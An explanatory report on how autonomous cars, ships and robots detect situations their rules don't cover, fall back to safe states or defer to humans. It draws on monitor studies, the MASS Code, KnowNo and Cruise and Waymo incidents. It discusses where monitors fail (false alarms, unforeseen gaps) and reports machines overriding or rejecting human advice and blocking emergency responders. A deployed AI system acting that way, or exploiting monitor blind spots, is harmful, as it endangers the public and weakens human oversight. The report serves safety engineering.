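Together, the monitors caught about half of the mistakes and needlessly rejected nearly a third of all images. When the researchers added heavy artificial fog, the out-of-distribution monitor caught almost every mistake, but only by rejecting about 95 per cent of the images. The researchers chose simple methods to illustrate the idea, so better ones exist, but they list needless rejection as an unsolved problem for all three types of monitor.

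Many other detectors take their score from a trained classifier. Some measure how far the classifier's internal representation of an input lies from those of the training data. Others use the classifier's confidence, assuming it will be lower for unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither score measures novelty. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence, because its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes aeroplanes from either. They trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard distance score separated the dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance, at 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

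Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data did not remove the problem. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes that tuning a detector for novelty also tends to make it worse at predicting the model's own errors. A more basic limit is that even a perfect novelty detector would miss some gaps in the rules, because it would not flag something familiar like the delivery van.

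### Asking a model whether the scene is odd

A scene can be odd even when every object in it is familiar, as when a truck is carrying a load of traffic lights. Earlier systems gave a language model a list of the objects the car had detected and asked whether the combination made sense. Newer ones show a picture of the scene to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.

*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 vision-language models. When asked only whether a traffic scene was anomalous, the most accurate model was right 85 per cent of the time but missed 30 per cent of the anomalies. Models often did better when they first had to describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather. The researchers used this method to help label thousands of photographs, then trained a small model on them.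 On a balanced test set of 1,020 images, this model found 91 per cent of the anomalies, and 97 per cent of its alarms were correct. It took less than a tenth of a second per image.

Video has proved harder. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) describes an observer that runs beside the driving software and hands over to a fail-safe system when it detects an anomaly. It answered in about half a second and caught 77.3 per cent of the hazardous stretches of video, but it also flagged 84 of the 180 normal ones. One way of compressing the model to save memory had worked about as well as the alternative on still photographs, but on video it cut the share of hazards caught to 10.6 per cent. Tests of a monitor therefore need to use the exact version that will run in the car.

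An unusual scene doesn't necessarily require an unusual response. A car should drive past a stop sign pictured on a billboard, but should stop for a fire hose lying across the road. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a monitor that checks the car's action as well as the scene. The monitor uses the start of a clip to predict whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait, then compares that prediction with what the car did.

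On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor caught 85 of 110 wrong actions and raised 15 false alarms over 125 right ones. A simpler monitor that judged each clip in one step caught 59 and raised 9 false alarms. When the monitor predicted the right action, its comparison was also right in 180 of 181 cases, so the hard part was working out what the scene required. In a closely related run, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions to harmless things but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a disguised hazard, which are usually more dangerous. The median clip took 46.9 seconds to process, which is fast enough to review a journey afterwards but far too slow for a moving car.

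None of these three experiments tested whether a rule covered the scene. The stop sign on the billboard is strange, but ordinary traffic law covers it, because a picture of a sign in an advertisement has no legal force.

### One real alarm in a hundred

Suppose that a car's rules do not cover one minute of driving in 10,000, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of those minutes but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. In a million minutes, the detector catches 99 of the 100 uncovered ones and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 covered ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are right, or about one in a hundred.

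In general, if *p* is the share of minutes that are uncovered, *r* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of covered minutes that it flags, the share of alarms that are right is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*. Raising *r* from 99 to 100 per cent would barely change it. For half the alarms to be right, *f* would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

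A car that drove for ten hours a day and stopped at every alarm would make about six needless stops a day, though it would meet a minute its rules did not cover only about once in 17 days. If a fleet of 1,000 such cars called for help instead, its staff would receive about 6,060 calls a day, of which 59 would be real. At two minutes each, the calls would take about 200 hours of work a day, nearly all of it on false alarms. Staff may start to dismiss alarms without looking, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists alert overload as one way monitoring fails.

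The published detectors do worse than the imaginary one. The small model trained by Brusnicki and colleagues scored 97 per cent partly because half the images in its test set were anomalous. Its results imply that it flagged about 3 per cent of normal images, so if one image in 10,000 were anomalous, only about one alarm in 300 would be right. For the video observer of Runwal and colleagues, only about one alarm in 6,000 would be right. That observer also makes a new judgement every two seconds, so at the same error rate it would raise about 14 false alarms a minute.

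Runwal and colleagues suggest acting only after several detections in a row. If errors were independent, requiring three consecutive flags would cut the imaginary detector's false alarms from one in a hundred to one in a million while still catching 97 per cent of real cases, and nearly every alarm would be right. But the errors are not independent, because each five-second stretch of their video shares three of its five frames with the next, and a billboard that triggers one false flag will probably still be in view two seconds later.

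An alarm that is right once in a hundred times is still informative, because it raises the chance that the situation is uncovered from one in 10,000 to one in a hundred. That is a good reason to slow down a little or run a more careful check, but not to stop in a live lane. Designers can calibrate the threshold at which a machine asks for help, although a stricter threshold misses more real cases. The rate of one uncovered minute in 10,000 is only an assumption, and the true rate is surely higher near a fire engine than on an empty motorway.

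### What the designers left off the list

All these monitors compare the situation with something people wrote down or collected, such as limits, preconditions or training images. A system cannot list what its designers failed to consider. Suppose a van blocks the lane, the centre line is broken, and an ambulance is coming up behind. Rule 3 applies, every measurement is within its limits, and the camera shows an ordinary street, so no monitor raises an alarm and the car pulls out in front of the ambulance.

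Language-model agents have the same difficulty with missing facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes actions that look proper and have the user's approval, but break an organisation's policy because of a fact the agent can't access. Asking the agent to check its own work would not help, since the fact would still be missing. Statisticians can estimate how many kinds of event a fleet of cars has yet to encounter, but a particular car can't use that estimate to detect that it is encountering one now.

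A monitor may not need to identify the cause, however, if it can detect the symptoms. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends watching for repeated replanning, rising uncertainty, tasks that take too long and safety filters that cut in often. Ethan, a research program for controlling unmanned aircraft, turns to ethical reasoning when it has no plan that works. Failed plans are good evidence that something is wrong, but a monitor that looks for them can miss a bad plan that works as intended. The car in front of the ambulance gets past the van without difficulty. The pilots of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 succeeded in freeing the jammed part of the tail, and the aircraft then went into a dive.

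A second approach is to monitor the assumptions behind the system's approval. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, proposed giving a machine a description of its own parts and another of the limits within which a regulator certified it. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10, the machine can conclude that the sensor is faulty without knowing why. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) does something similar for open-source driving software. The researchers proved that a simplified model of the controller was safe, then monitored whether the real software stayed close enough to the model for the proof to apply.

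Strict monitoring of assumptions can bring back the false alarms. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) reports that the simulator differed so much from the mathematical model that a full check would have disabled the method in most situations, so the researchers kept only the most safety-critical part of the check. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that an assumption can fail between checks, and that finding no violation doesn't prove the assumption holds. No one can monitor an assumption they never noticed making, such as that no emergency vehicle is waiting behind the car.

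Designers could also run several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the company's published specification of how its models should behave. Where the five disagreed most, all of them failed the check in 9.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent where they disagreed least. The researchers found contradictions and ambiguities in the specification behind many of these failures. In other cases very different answers all passed, which suggests the specification did not settle the choice.

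Disagreement between models is therefore a useful but unreliable sign that the rules are unclear. The three models that Zhang and colleagues used as judges agreed only moderately, partly because they interpreted the specification differently. Models can also agree where the rules are unclear. In one of the airline tasks that Cao studied, a clause allowed compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. Three models from different companies tried the task four times each. They consistently took the change or cancellation to be a precondition and refused to pay, while the official answer was to pay. Cao considers both readings defensible, but a monitor that checked for disagreement would not have flagged the clause.

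Models that learned from similar data are likely to miss the same things. Two vision systems that were never trained to detect ambulances will both report a clear road when an ambulance is on it. Combining all three approaches would catch more mistakes, but would probably also reject more correct readings. In the runway experiment, each extra monitor caught mistakes that the others had missed, but also rejected more images that the model had read correctly.

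## Stopping or falling back to a predefined safe state

Designers can give a machine a single response to any trouble it detects, usually to stop, so that it does not have to work out what the trouble is. In legal terms, this is default prohibition with one action that is always allowed.

A *fallback state* is a predefined condition that a system enters when it cannot continue normally. In automated driving, it is called the *minimal risk condition*. SAE International's J3016 standard, the source of most automated driving vocabulary, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot or should not finish its trip. The vehicle may stop in its lane, or it may first pull out of traffic or drive back to a depot. The risk is minimal only compared with the other available options, so the condition can still be quite dangerous.

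### Four premises

The argument for relying on fallback states needs four premises:

1. The system can recognise that it is out of its depth.
2. A safe state exists.
3. The system can reach that state safely.
4. It can stay there safely until help arrives or the problem passes.

If all four are true, the machine can get through an unforeseen situation without understanding it. This helps engineers a lot, because they can examine a handful of states far more thoroughly than an endless variety of situations. A test team can make a car pull over ten thousand times, in rain, in the dark and with a flat tyre, but no comparable test exists for good judgement. Other people can also easily predict what a stationary machine will do.

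Rule 8 of COLREG similarly requires human crews to slow down or stop their ship if they need more time to assess a situation. Often the only downside is delay. If the car with the toy rulebook waits behind the delivery van, its passenger will probably be a few minutes late.

False alarms and missed warnings both weaken the first premise. Even a correct warning is useless if the software then does the wrong thing. In May 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles because of floods. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the cars might slow but not stop on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. The software had the information it needed to stop, which was the right response. NHTSA warned that entering the water could cause a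 loss of control. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the cars' weather limits and updated their maps.

The other three premises depend heavily on the kind of machine.

| | Car | Ship in a busy strait | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual fallback | Stop in lane or at the roadside | Slow down, hold position or anchor | Divert and land |
| Time to reach it | Seconds to minutes | Many minutes | Minutes to hours |
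| How long it can last | Hours, if nobody needs the space | Until wind, current or traffic makes it unsafe | Indefinitely on the ground, but only as long as the fuel lasts in the air |
| Main danger | Vehicles behind, blocked roads | Drifting, ships that can't turn in time | Having no runway within reach |

Stopping in its lane easily satisfies the third premise, because the car needs only its brakes, but it may fail the fourth. In February 2026, a Waymo in Los Angeles stopped behind a crashed SUV that was partly blocking the lane. While stationary, the Waymo was in a collision involving a first responder's vehicle, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, which reproduces Waymo's account. Nobody reported an injury. A car is safer once it has pulled over, but to do so it may have to cross other lanes with whatever sensors still work.

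Ships have more trouble stopping. The IMO's manoeuvring standards allow a ship to travel up to 15 times its length in an emergency stopping test, which is 4.5 kilometres for a 300-metre ship. COLREG also discourages anchoring in narrow channels and traffic lanes, where other ships have little room to go round. The Suez Canal collision began when a ship had to anchor in the channel. An anchor may also fail to hold, as the *Belpareil*'s did.

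A disabled ship can show two red lights to signal that it is "not under command", and most other vessels must keep out of its way. But COLREG reserves this status for ships that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require because of an exceptional circumstance. It is unclear whether a ship with a working engine and rudder qualifies when its software has no usable plan.

An aircraft has to keep flying to reach its fallback state. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020 for small aircraft, can take over from an incapacitated pilot, pick an airport, land and stop on the runway. It needs an aircraft that still flies more or less normally, so a similar system would not have solved the problem on Flight 1549. Regulators normally require twin-engine airliners to stay within an hour's single-engine flight of a suitable airport, so that the crew can reach a runway if an engine fails. Operators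 need special approval to go further.

### The MASS Code's chain

The International Maritime Organization's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* sets out the most explicit scheme of this kind. Each automated system on the ship has its own operational design domain. The ship as a whole has an *operational envelope*, which describes what it can do and its limits, including area, weather, traffic and the division of work between people and software. The envelope must allow for breakdowns that designers can reasonably foresee. The examples in this table are invented.

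| Stage | When it applies | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The ship is within its envelope | Both radars work |
| Degraded state | One system is outside its design domain, but the ship is still within its envelope | One radar fails and the other takes over |
| Fallback state | The ship leaves its envelope | The second radar fails in fog, so the ship anchors |
| Contingency plan | The deviation goes beyond any predefined fallback state | The anchor drags and the master calls for tugs |

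Paragraph 8.4 of the Code calls for designers to define in advance how the ship enters each fallback state, what it does in that state and how it recovers, and to make all of this testable. They must also assess the risks, and being in a fallback state must not create an "intolerable" risk. Depending on that assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at all times. Elsewhere the Code uses the term for a system that continues at reduced performance, so a fallback does not have to involve stopping.

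The Code also provides for failure to reach a fallback state. It counts operating outside the envelope without having reached a fallback state as an *unsafe state*, lists an alert for a ship that cannot enter a fallback state, and, in paragraph 8.5, calls for contingency plans.

Each of these steps depends on someone having foreseen the problem. Paragraph 8.4.1 describes fallback states as addressing failures or conditions "identified at the design stage". The official form for recording a ship's contingency plans has two columns, one for the conditions that activate each plan and one for its predefined actions. A ship with complete papers could therefore still meet a problem that none of them covers.

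The best answer to the complaint that fallbacks work only for foreseen problems is to trigger them on a symptom, as some monitors do. This solves part of the problem, because one response then covers any number of causes. For example, the Code envisages a fallback state when a ship loses its connection to the people supervising it, whatever the reason.

However, whether the response is safe can still depend on the cause. Anchoring is a sensible way for a ship to wait for a technician to fix an aerial, but a bad idea if pirates have jammed the signal. Designers still have to foresee the circumstances in which the fallback state would itself be dangerous, though there are fewer of these than there are things that could go wrong.

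A more basic problem is that a ship, like the car behind the delivery van, can be within its envelope when the rules do not cover its situation. In clear weather and with sound equipment, nothing would trigger a fallback for the container ship between the tanker and the ferry, and stopping would breach its duty to the ferry. The Code suggests that owners could include a limit on traffic density in the envelope, such as a set number of ships within six nautical miles. A low limit would put many such encounters outside the envelope, but the ship would then have to fall back in heavy traffic, where that is hardest.

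The Code leaves people to handle situations that the contingency plans do not cover. It says crews should base their emergency procedures on those plans and adjust them "as needed", and that the master should be able to take control when an emergency alarm sounds.

### A pullover that dragged a pedestrian

In August 2023, a California regulator let Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, expand to round-the-clock commercial service. Days later, its cars froze at intersections, blocked emergency responders and collided with a fire engine, according to a background paper from the California State Assembly. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had no formal power short of suspending or revoking Cruise's permit. It chose instead to work with the company to halve the fleet voluntarily.

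On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Their report, published in January 2024, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. A side camera had captured the woman's legs, but the software did not track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

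The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

Moving out of traffic after a crash is good practice in most cases, so engineers had good reason to build it in. The third premise failed here. The car had already stopped, and the danger came from moving it to a place its software rated as safer. To choose correctly between stopping at once and pulling over, the software needed accurate information about what the car had hit and where the person was. Choosing between two fallback states can require as much understanding of the situation as ordinary driving does, although fallback states are attractive because they seem to make that understanding unnecessary.

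A rule never to move after a collision would have prevented this injury, but it would also leave a car on a railway crossing after a minor bump. Cruise's remedy improved the software's handling of one kind of case, which is worthwhile, but the next unusual collision may require a distinction that nobody has programmed.

### Robotaxis at emergency scenes

By summer 2026, the problems Cruise had in August 2023 had become a national issue. In a letter to developers dated 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter gave no figures and named no company. Axios (*Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*, 2026) and The Next Web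 (*NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*) both interpreted it as referring mainly to Waymo, which has the largest US fleet.

The letter covers cars that block ambulances by standing still and cars that drive into fire scenes when they should stop. Making the software quicker to stop would help keep cars out of fire scenes but probably worsen the problem of blocked ambulances.

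Autonomous cars have sometimes stayed stopped for too long. In August 2025, one became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, California. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Advances*, a statement from the senator's office in support of a bill. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that a woman spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos at an intersection before calling the police.

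Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which cars stopped correctly for a school bus but set off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A fallback rule specifies when a car should stop, but these cars also had to determine when they could go, which required them to identify why they were waiting.

In its letter, NHTSA called the inability to handle emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", a term safety engineers use when a system is inadequate for a situation even though no part has broken. NHTSA also rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases". If emergency scenes are a normal part of driving, manufacturers should write and test specific behaviour for them rather than leave them to a general fallback.

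NHTSA told developers to put resources into the problem immediately and to present their solutions in meetings by the end of July. It said it would use its enforcement powers against developers that did not address significant safety concerns. It was also working on performance standards for automated vehicles and on its first major guidance to developers since 2017, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

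Waymo had begun to respond before the letter. After a power cut stalled many of its cars in San Francisco in December 2025, it promised better emergency protocols, more work with first responders and software that would make its cars cross intersections more decisively, according to Reuters' *Waymo vows to improve emergency response protocols after San Francisco power outage* (2025). It also made an online course for first responders with GHSA, an association of state highway safety officials. Training helps firefighters deal with a stopped car, but it doesn't improve where the car stops. In July 2026 first responders' leaders were still telling regulators that the fleets' performance was "backsliding", according to Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*.

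Waymo has found it hard to make a fix for freeway driving last. It recalled its software in June 2026 because its cars had driven into freeway construction zones. NHTSA (2026) records that the new version was meant to recognise the zones better, slow down near them and respond better to emergency vehicles there, and that the cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo counted eleven more incidents involving closed lanes, none of which caused a collision or injury. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) reported that, in one case that month, a Waymo was filmed trying to get past police cars that were slowing all the traffic behind them.

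California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company withdrew from freeways nationwide. At the end of November, Waymo announced two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, explains that one recall involved closed freeway lanes and the other involved cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. For now, Waymo is addressing the freeway problem by keeping its cars off freeways. This fallback state applies to the whole service and is sounder than stopping in a live lane, because the company can enter it before any car is in trouble.

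None of this contradicts Waymo's claim, which Rivers repeats, that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving while creating new ones, including disruption to emergency services. Crash counts leave out harms such as a patient's longer wait for an ambulance.

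Texas introduced licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Senate Bill 2807, a 2025 Texas statute, also requires operators to certify that their vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. A vehicle can reach that condition while blocking a fire engine, so the emergency response plans complement the certification.

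The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let emergency officials draw an electronic boundary around an incident and require manufacturers to direct their cars to leave the area within two minutes. First responders must also have access to a manual override. SB 1246 became law on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). As described in an earlier California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have companies immediately dispatch local technicians who could move a stuck vehicle. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports penalties for blockages lasting more than 30 minutes.

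A car that has stopped because it can't interpret the scene around it will have difficulty following the two-minute rule, since it has to leave when it may still not know how to proceed. Designers will need to provide a safe way out of the fallback state as well as a way in, which the MASS Code already calls for on ships.

### When to stop

A rough calculation shows what the decision depends on. Suppose that an alarm is right with probability *q*, that carrying on when it is right would do an expected harm *H*, and that stopping would prevent that harm but do an expected harm *D* whether or not the alarm is right. Stopping is then better when

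*qH* > *D*.

If only one alarm in a hundred is right, stopping is justified only when ignoring a correct alarm would do more than a hundred times as much harm as stopping. Stopping may well be justified for a car that can pull into an empty parking bay, because this causes a short delay, while carrying on could kill someone. It may not be justified if the car would block the entrance to a fire station, since that could also lead to a death.

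*D* is not fixed either, because it grows the longer the car stays and depends on what other machines are doing. Traffic can flow around one stationary car, but a hundred cars with the same software that stop for the same reason can close a district, even though each may be in a state that its manufacturer tested and found safe. Testing a fallback state on a single car would not reveal this.

Stopping is a sound default when all of these conditions hold:

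- the machine can slow down without endangering whoever is behind it
- it can stand clear of anyone who urgently needs to pass
- the place is not becoming more dangerous, as it would with a spreading fire or a rising flood
- someone can move the machine soon if it cannot move itself

Many machines can stop safely most of the time. A delivery robot on a wide pavement nearly always can, and so can a car on a quiet street. A manufacturer that replaced stopping with a more sophisticated response in these cases would need good evidence that the replacement was safer.

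When one of the conditions fails, stopping is still a decision that can harm people. A stationary car can block an ambulance, for example. The system therefore needs a second option, even one as simple as creeping forward to the next gap at the kerb.

Designers can also make the conditions hold more often by having the machine plan where it could stop before it needs to. British drivers must not enter a yellow box junction until their exit is clear, except for some right turns, so that they don't get stuck in the middle if traffic halts. A robotaxi could apply the same rule to railway crossings, hospital entrances and the street outside a fire station. A ship could wait in open water until its route through the strait was clear.

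## Asking a human to decide

When a machine stops because its software can't interpret a scene, designers often have a person decide what it should do next. *Deferral* means handing a decision to a human, and it takes four main forms.

| Form | What the person does | Who controls the machine | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking back control | Takes over from the software on the spot | The person | A driver takes the wheel when the car asks |
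| Remote driving | Steers from elsewhere | The person | An operator drives a stuck car to the kerb |
| Remote assistance | Answers a question or gives advice | The software | An assistant confirms that a junction is safe to cross |
| Prior approval | Accepts or rejects a plan before the machine acts on it | The software, within the plan | A ship's master approves the route |

American robotaxi and driverless truck companies mostly use remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, does not allow remote driving. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that the company's staff only give information or advice, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe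 way to do so.

Deferral is attractive because it puts a skilled person back into the job. Nobody has to write down in advance what a competent driver would do at a strange road closure if a competent driver can look at it and decide. For this to work, several things have to be true at once:

- there is time for the person to understand the situation and answer
- the connection works
- the person can see whatever matters
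- someone is free to help
- the machine will do what the person decides

Remote assistance is hard to reconcile with the last condition, because if a car can reject advice, its software still makes the final decision in situations where its makers doubted it would decide well. This protects passengers from a careless or outdated answer, but it could also leave the car stuck. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, raises the possibility that a car might reject everything its remote assistants can recommend. The software can also accept advice it should have rejected. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

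### A human master for every ship

Under the IMO's MASS Code, every autonomous ship, whatever its mode of operation, should have a human master with the means to intervene. The master may work ashore only when nobody is on board. The controls for overriding the navigation software should be simple and independent of that software, and they should take effect immediately.

Paragraph 8.7 of the Code is more ambitious. On the premise that a ship operating without any human interaction has limitations, it says the crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software without risk to the task. They should first have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation. These provisions could become mandatory as early as 2028, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026).

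Whether a person has ample time to decide depends partly on the other ships. If two vessels approach head-on at 16 knots each, and the software on one of them asks for help when they are three nautical miles apart, they will meet in about five and a half minutes. If that ship is a large bulk carrier, it needs over two minutes to turn through 90 degrees, which leaves its master roughly three minutes to find out why the software has asked, check what else is nearby and choose a manoeuvre. An officer already on watch could probably do this in time, but a master ashore who was dealing with another ship might not. The Code provides for workstations that show alerts from several ships, and its chapter on manning sets no limit on how many ships one master may have.

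Paragraph 8.7 suits slower problems much better, such as a storm that will reach the route tomorrow. Owners could make it achievable in fast encounters by having the software ask early and by keeping ships out of waters where the software couldn't do so. But those waters are mostly crowded, so avoiding them would also mean avoiding many of the cases in which owners most wanted a human to decide.

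### Taking over at short notice

Most experiments on sudden handovers have involved cars. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond when they needed to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers in a simulator could take over at their own pace, and their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

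A driver who has just taken the wheel may not yet be driving well. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. These drivers were already in the car and knew how to drive on the road ahead, while a person who takes over in a situation the rules do not cover must also work out what to do. In a simulation of Flight 1549, a 35-second delay was enough to prevent a successful return to a runway.

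Professional training helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. In 2009 ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft could still fly, and the crew had a procedure for unreliable speed readings. But they pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, and apparently never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

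The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained part of the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice and leaves them the rare cases that demand the most skill. Remote assistants may partly avoid this problem, because someone who handles requests from thousands of cars probably sees more strange road scenes in a month than most drivers see in years. But they see these scenes on a screen, usually after the car has stopped.

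### Calculating when to ask

A machine will act on bad guesses if it asks for help too rarely and overwhelm the people who answer if it asks too often. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to balance these risks. The paper's system, KnowNo, plans for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should ask which to use.

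KnowNo uses a statistical method called *conformal prediction*. Developers first calibrate the system:

1. They collect *N* example situations and label the right action in each.
2. For each example, they record 1 minus the score that the language model gave the right action. A high number means the model thought the right action unlikely.
3. They choose an acceptable failure rate, *ε*, and sort the numbers from low to high. The number in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, is *q*.

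The robot then does the following in each new situation:

1. The language model lists four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which is right. Its probability for each option is that option's score.
3. The robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − *q*.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

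Ren and colleagues used 400 examples. For a failure rate of 15 per cent, *q* is the 341st number. Suppose *q* is 0.7, so the robot keeps options scoring at least 0.3. If the plastic bowl scores 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, the robot keeps both and asks. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and that option scored 0.9, the robot would go ahead.

The method guarantees that

*P*(the right option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − *ε*.

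The guarantee follows from ranking the 400 examples and the new situation together, from the highest probability the model gave the right action to the lowest. If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 401 places. The robot discards the right option only if the new situation lands in one of the last 60 places, a chance of 60/401, or just under 15 per cent. If people answer correctly, the robot therefore completes at least 85 per cent of its tasks. Ren and colleagues also tighten the setting slightly to be 99 per cent confident that the guarantee holds for the particular examples they collected.

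The guarantee doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate, because a poor model rules out fewer options and the robot asks for help more often. In experiments with simulated and real robots, KnowNo needed 10 to 24 per cent less help than the baseline methods.

The weak point of KnowNo's guarantee is the assumption that the new situation comes from the same source as the examples. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists this assumption, called exchangeability, as a condition of the guarantee. It is doubtful in a situation nobody foresaw, because the examples will not include anything like it. The model may give a wrong action a score of 0.95, and the robot will carry it out without asking.

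The guarantee also applies only to the average over all cases. Suppose one task in ten is unusual and the robot fails at all of these unusual tasks. If it succeeds at 95 per cent of the rest, its overall success rate is 85.5 per cent, which meets the target.

Researchers have since extended the method. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) learns a score that depends on the context. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) lets the robot learn as well as act or ask, but still calibrates on examples from the conditions in which the robot will work. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a robust form of conformal prediction to handle changed conditions.

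If the probability of any event differs by at most 10 percentage points between the examples and the new conditions, an 85 per cent guarantee falls to 75 per cent. To restore it, developers would have to calibrate for 95 per cent, and the robot would ask for help more often. This is a reasonable way to allow for a known kind of change, such as poorer light, but nobody can say how large the change might be in a situation that nobody has imagined.

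KnowNo's guarantee also takes for granted that a person is available whenever the robot asks.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars follow a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

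Waymo (2026) later gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. For the first few hours they had no notable problems with the dark signals. At about 5 pm, the cars sent many more requests for confirmation than usual, and the answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm and began parking the cars or calling them back to depots. At a hearing in March, a manager said the company had not cancelled trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations (The Voice of San Francisco).

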